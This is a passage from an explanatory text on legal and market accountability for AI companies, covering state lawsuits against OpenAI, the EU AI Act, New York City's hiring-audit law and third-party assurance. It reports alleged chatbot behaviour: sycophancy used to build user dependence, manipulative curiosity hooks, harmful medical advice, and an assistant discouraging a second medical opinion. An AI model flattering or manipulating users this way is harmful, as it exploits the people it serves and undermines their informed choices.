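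Such a case can turn a promise into a legal duty, as it did for Facebook. In 2012 the company settled FTC charges that it had misled users about the privacy of their data, and accepted an order not to misrepresent its privacy practices. The FTC later accused Facebook of violating the order, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion. The government was in a much stronger position the second time because it was enforcing an order rather than complaining about a broken promise.

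American courts often dismiss vague praise as "puffery", meaning talk that no reasonable buyer would rely on. "We care deeply about safety" is therefore legally safer for a company to say than "outside experts test every model before release". This gives company lawyers a reason to remove the details that would let outsiders check whether the company follows a principle. The rules on omissions and unfairness limit the benefit of staying vague, since a company can break them without having promised anything.

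### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. The suits mainly allege that the company told the public its products were safe when they were not. They allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence.

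In these cases, the states put the defenders' reply into practice by using OpenAI's own statements as evidence. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the complaints accuse the company of creating a façade of safety. They cite its largely abandoned non-profit status, an unfulfilled pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety research, and the age ratings it claimed for its app. Florida's earlier suit is similar. Its *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) begins with the words "Not so" and a footnote to OpenAI's page on parental controls.

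Arizona's legal claims correspond closely to several of the demands that human-centred AI makes. As Zweifel-Keegan summarises them in *A view from DC*, they allege that OpenAI:

- made false statements about safety, suitability for teenagers, human oversight and app ratings
- hid its use of dark patterns, such as sycophancy and human-like behaviour, to make users dependent
- designed a dangerous and addictive product without adequate testing or age checks
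- offered unlicensed and often inaccurate medical, legal and accounting advice
- failed to secure its test environments and hid the resulting hacking incidents from consumers

The claim about addictive design alleges unfairness, so it doesn't depend on a false statement. If it succeeds, a company couldn't protect itself just by promising less. On the claim about dark patterns, the state would have to prove its allegation that OpenAI used flattery to build dependence and concealed this. Showing that the models flatter people wouldn't be enough. OpenAI has instead attributed the GPT-4o episode to a mistake in training.

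The states want civil penalties and damages, as well as court orders that would go well beyond correcting a misleading advertisement and change how ChatGPT works. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some also want to restrict self-improving AI unless OpenAI can show that such AI is aligned with human values.

OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reproduces a statement in which the company concedes that no system can be perfect and says it wants to work with states on industry-wide policies. OpenAI also introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the alleged incidents may predate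 that version, though the states doubt it is safer. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, found that some of the teen version's protections didn't work as intended.

All of these claims are still allegations, and no court appears to have ruled on their merits by early December 2026. The eight states filed in their own courts, and Zweifel-Keegan says they aim to try the cases before local juries, so the outcomes could differ. Florida's suit, from June, has moved a little further, but only on the question of which court should hear it. *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reports that a federal judge returned the case to state court.

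More states have since sued OpenAI. Texas also sued the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, as Law360 reported in *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. In November, California sued over allegedly deceptive safety claims and called OpenAI a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026).

Lawsuits can influence companies before any verdict. Kentucky sued Character.ai's maker earlier in 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) calls the suit the first state action against an AI chatbot and reports that by May some companies had begun to change their policies and practices in case they were investigated. These changes might protect users, or they might only make marketing more careful. In October, the FTC reportedly demanded documents from OpenAI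 and Anthropic that cover both possibilities, including marketing materials and records of security incidents and safeguards.

### Laws that regulate the design

Deception law mostly applies after something has gone wrong. Other laws set out in advance what a company's product must or must not do. The EU's AI Act is the broadest of these.

Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques if those techniques seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It also bans systems that exploit someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation in a similar way. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

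The requirement of significant harm narrows the ban. A companion app that answers a goodbye with a curiosity hook may well be manipulative, and it changes what the user does. But a regulator would struggle to call the loss of 82 seconds significant harm unless it could show that repeated hooks made people lose sleep or become dependent. The assistant that talked a customer out of a second opinion before spinal surgery would be a much stronger case. Ordinary EU consumer law has no such harm threshold and may cover some of the milder tactics.

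Since August 2026, the Act's simpler disclosure duty has required providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Microsoft's researchers dropped almost the same rule from their 2019 guidelines because it applied to too few products. An inspector can check compliance with the Act's duty in minutes, but a compliant chatbot can still leave users with no idea how often its answers are wrong.

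The duty of human oversight is more demanding. Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, must design them so that the people in charge can understand the system's limits, avoid over-relying on it, override its output and stop it. Most general chatbot conversations fall outside the high-risk category.

The oversight duty was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed it. As The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July moved the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for systems such as hiring software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products, such as lifts. Makers of hiring software therefore have 16 more months before a binding European oversight duty applies to them.

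People who think a company has broken the Act can complain to a national authority. The Act doesn't give them a right to compensation, so someone who has lost money would have to rely on other laws.

Some US states regulate companion chatbots directly. New York's law, in effect since November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users at least every three hours of continuous use that they are not talking to a human. The attorney general enforces it. California's law, in force since January 2026, also requires a procedure for suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them every three hours to take a break. People injured by a violation can themselves sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

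These laws are specific enough to enforce, but they require measures that researchers have barely tested. A company meets the break-reminder requirement by showing a reminder after three hours, whether or not anyone takes a break. A rule about outcomes would avoid this problem, but users' wellbeing is hard to measure and a company controls only part of it.

Montana's privacy law addresses product design more directly. According to Zweifel-Keegan, it bars companies from using a design feature to "significantly increase, sustain, or extend" a minor's use of a product without consent. A curiosity hook aimed at a 15-year-old might break this rule even if it caused no other harm. A company's own A/B tests would be useful evidence because they could show how much longer the feature kept people talking.

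### What happened to New York City's hiring law

New York City offers a test of whether a precise legal duty is enough. Its Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers employers that use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions. An employer must:

1. get an independent auditor to test the tool for bias within the year before it uses the tool
2. publish a summary of the results
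3. tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days beforehand

The audit compares selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these. In the invented hiring company, the auditor would divide group B's selection rate of 31% by group A's 45% to get an impact ratio of 0.69, which the employer would have to publish.

The law sets no minimum ratio, so the employer could publish 0.69, keep using the software and still comply with it, although other laws against discrimination apply. It also doesn't require a comparison by age, so the audit could miss the low recommendation rate for qualified applicants over 50.

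Compliance appears to have been far from perfect. In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit.

The other 95% didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used automated tools at all. The city's rules also cover a tool only if it carries more weight than any other criterion, overrules human conclusions or is the sole basis for a decision. An employer can therefore decide that the law doesn't apply because its recruiters still make the real choice. Outsiders can't see how the recruiters use the scores, so they can't tell from a missing report whether an employer broke the law. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for this situation.

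An official audit with better access found weak enforcement. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department had relied mainly on complaints and received only two in two years. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline, three quarters didn't reach the right place.

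Relying on complaints to enforce this law makes little sense because rejected applicants usually can't tell whether software ranked them low. They have even less reason to suspect it if the employer never sent the required notice, so employers that disclose nothing are the most likely to escape complaints.

The fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, so a full year of violations could cost about $546,500. If an employer thinks it has a one-in-a-hundred chance of paying that, its expected cost is under $5,500, which could easily be less than the price of an audit. Raising the chance to one in five would bring the expected cost to about $109,000 without changing the fines.

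The New York case shows that a precise legal duty can have little more force than a voluntary commitment when employers are free to decide whether the law covers them and the authority rarely checks. A public register of automated hiring tools would help with both problems, because employers would have to declare a tool before anyone complained.

### Third-party assurance

Inspectors need a method as well as access. An impact ratio can reveal unequal results, but it doesn't show who ignored the problem or whether anyone could have stopped the launch. Third-party assurance is meant to cover both the results and the decisions behind them. People outside the organisation examine how it built a system and how well the system works, then report what it should improve.

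In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) distinguish assurance from auditing. They use "audit" for a review that concentrates on outcomes, usually comes after release and looks for failures to comply. Assurance, as they use the term, continues throughout development and aims at improvement. Other researchers use "audit" for both.

The prototype has four parts. A responsibility matrix sets out what leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and affected communities should do at each stage. An interview guide gives the assessor questions for each group. The assessor then uses a maturity matrix to score the process and its outcomes separately against good practice, and a report template to turn the findings into recommendations.

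Separate scores for process and outcomes are useful because a single average can hide the reason for a failure. The invented hiring company might score well on process, because it has a documented review and regular fairness tests, but poorly on outcomes, because older applicants still do badly. It would need a better model or better data. Another company might get equal results this year by luck and have no plan to test the next version. Both could get the same average, although the second company mainly needs a better procedure.

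The prototype is based on the assumption that good processes tend to produce good systems, which Kim and colleagues don't try to prove. The assumption is reasonable, but a company could learn to produce excellent paperwork for a mediocre product. Scoring outcomes as well makes this easier to notice.

The team tried the framework on a large private firm's tool for tagging business documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts in assurance, auditing or governance. They report early evidence that different organisations can use the framework and that it helps identify problems specific to each system. The trials also showed that assessors need flexibility and that the timing of an assessment matters.

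The framework is promising, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers who designed it also ran both trials, and the experts mostly judged how useful it seemed. Kim and colleagues call for larger and longer studies. One good design would randomly assign similar projects to early assurance or ordinary review, then compare how many serious problems remained at launch.

Assessors' independence will also be hard to protect. If a company chooses and pays its assessor, the assessor has a reason to be lenient, as in financial auditing, where Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts while earning large fees from the company. If the assessment is voluntary, the company can also keep a bad report to itself. A law could require publication and let a regulator appoint the assessor, but AI doesn't yet have an established profession of trained assessors.

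### What customers can reward

Market pressure could in theory help hold companies to their stated principles without inspectors or a law that may be out of date in two years. If people prefer trustworthy products, companies that build them should gain customers. But this depends on how well customers can tell which products are trustworthy.

Customers can check some qualities before they choose a product, such as its price or whether it carries ads. They discover others by using it, such as whether an assistant keeps interrupting. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, a companion that grabbed the user's arm made people much more likely to say they would leave the app. A company that treats users badly in ways they can notice therefore risks losing them.

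But people may use a product for years without learning how its maker handles their deleted chats, or whether a missed tax deduction was the chatbot's fault. Competition can even make such problems worse, because a firm that removed flattery and the curiosity hook might lose customers to one that kept them. People rated flattering advice as better, and the hook kept users talking without measurably hurting the company.

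Large business customers are in a better position because they can hire specialists, demand test results and put conditions in a contract. This may help explain why companies usually don't train on these customers' data by default and why the most transparent AI developers sell mainly to businesses. But a business customer protects its own interests. An employer buying hiring software can reward a supplier for speed and low cost, while the applicants the software rejects have no say in the purchase.

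Regulation can strengthen market pressure by making companies disclose qualities that buyers can't see for themselves. If suppliers of hiring software had to publish an assurance report for each product, employers could compare them, and those worried about discrimination suits would have a reason to do so. The reports would have to be comparable across products and hard to fake, so someone would still need to check them.

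Companies sometimes ask for rules that bind their competitors. In August 2026, Meta accepted stronger child-safety measures as part of an $18 billion settlement with nearly every US state, and quickly urged its rivals to adopt similar ones. OpenAI has likewise called for industry-wide policies. Both companies have an obvious interest in sharing the burden, but they also have a point. If only one app limits how long teenagers can chat, some will move to an app without a limit, and the first company will lose those users without making them any safer.
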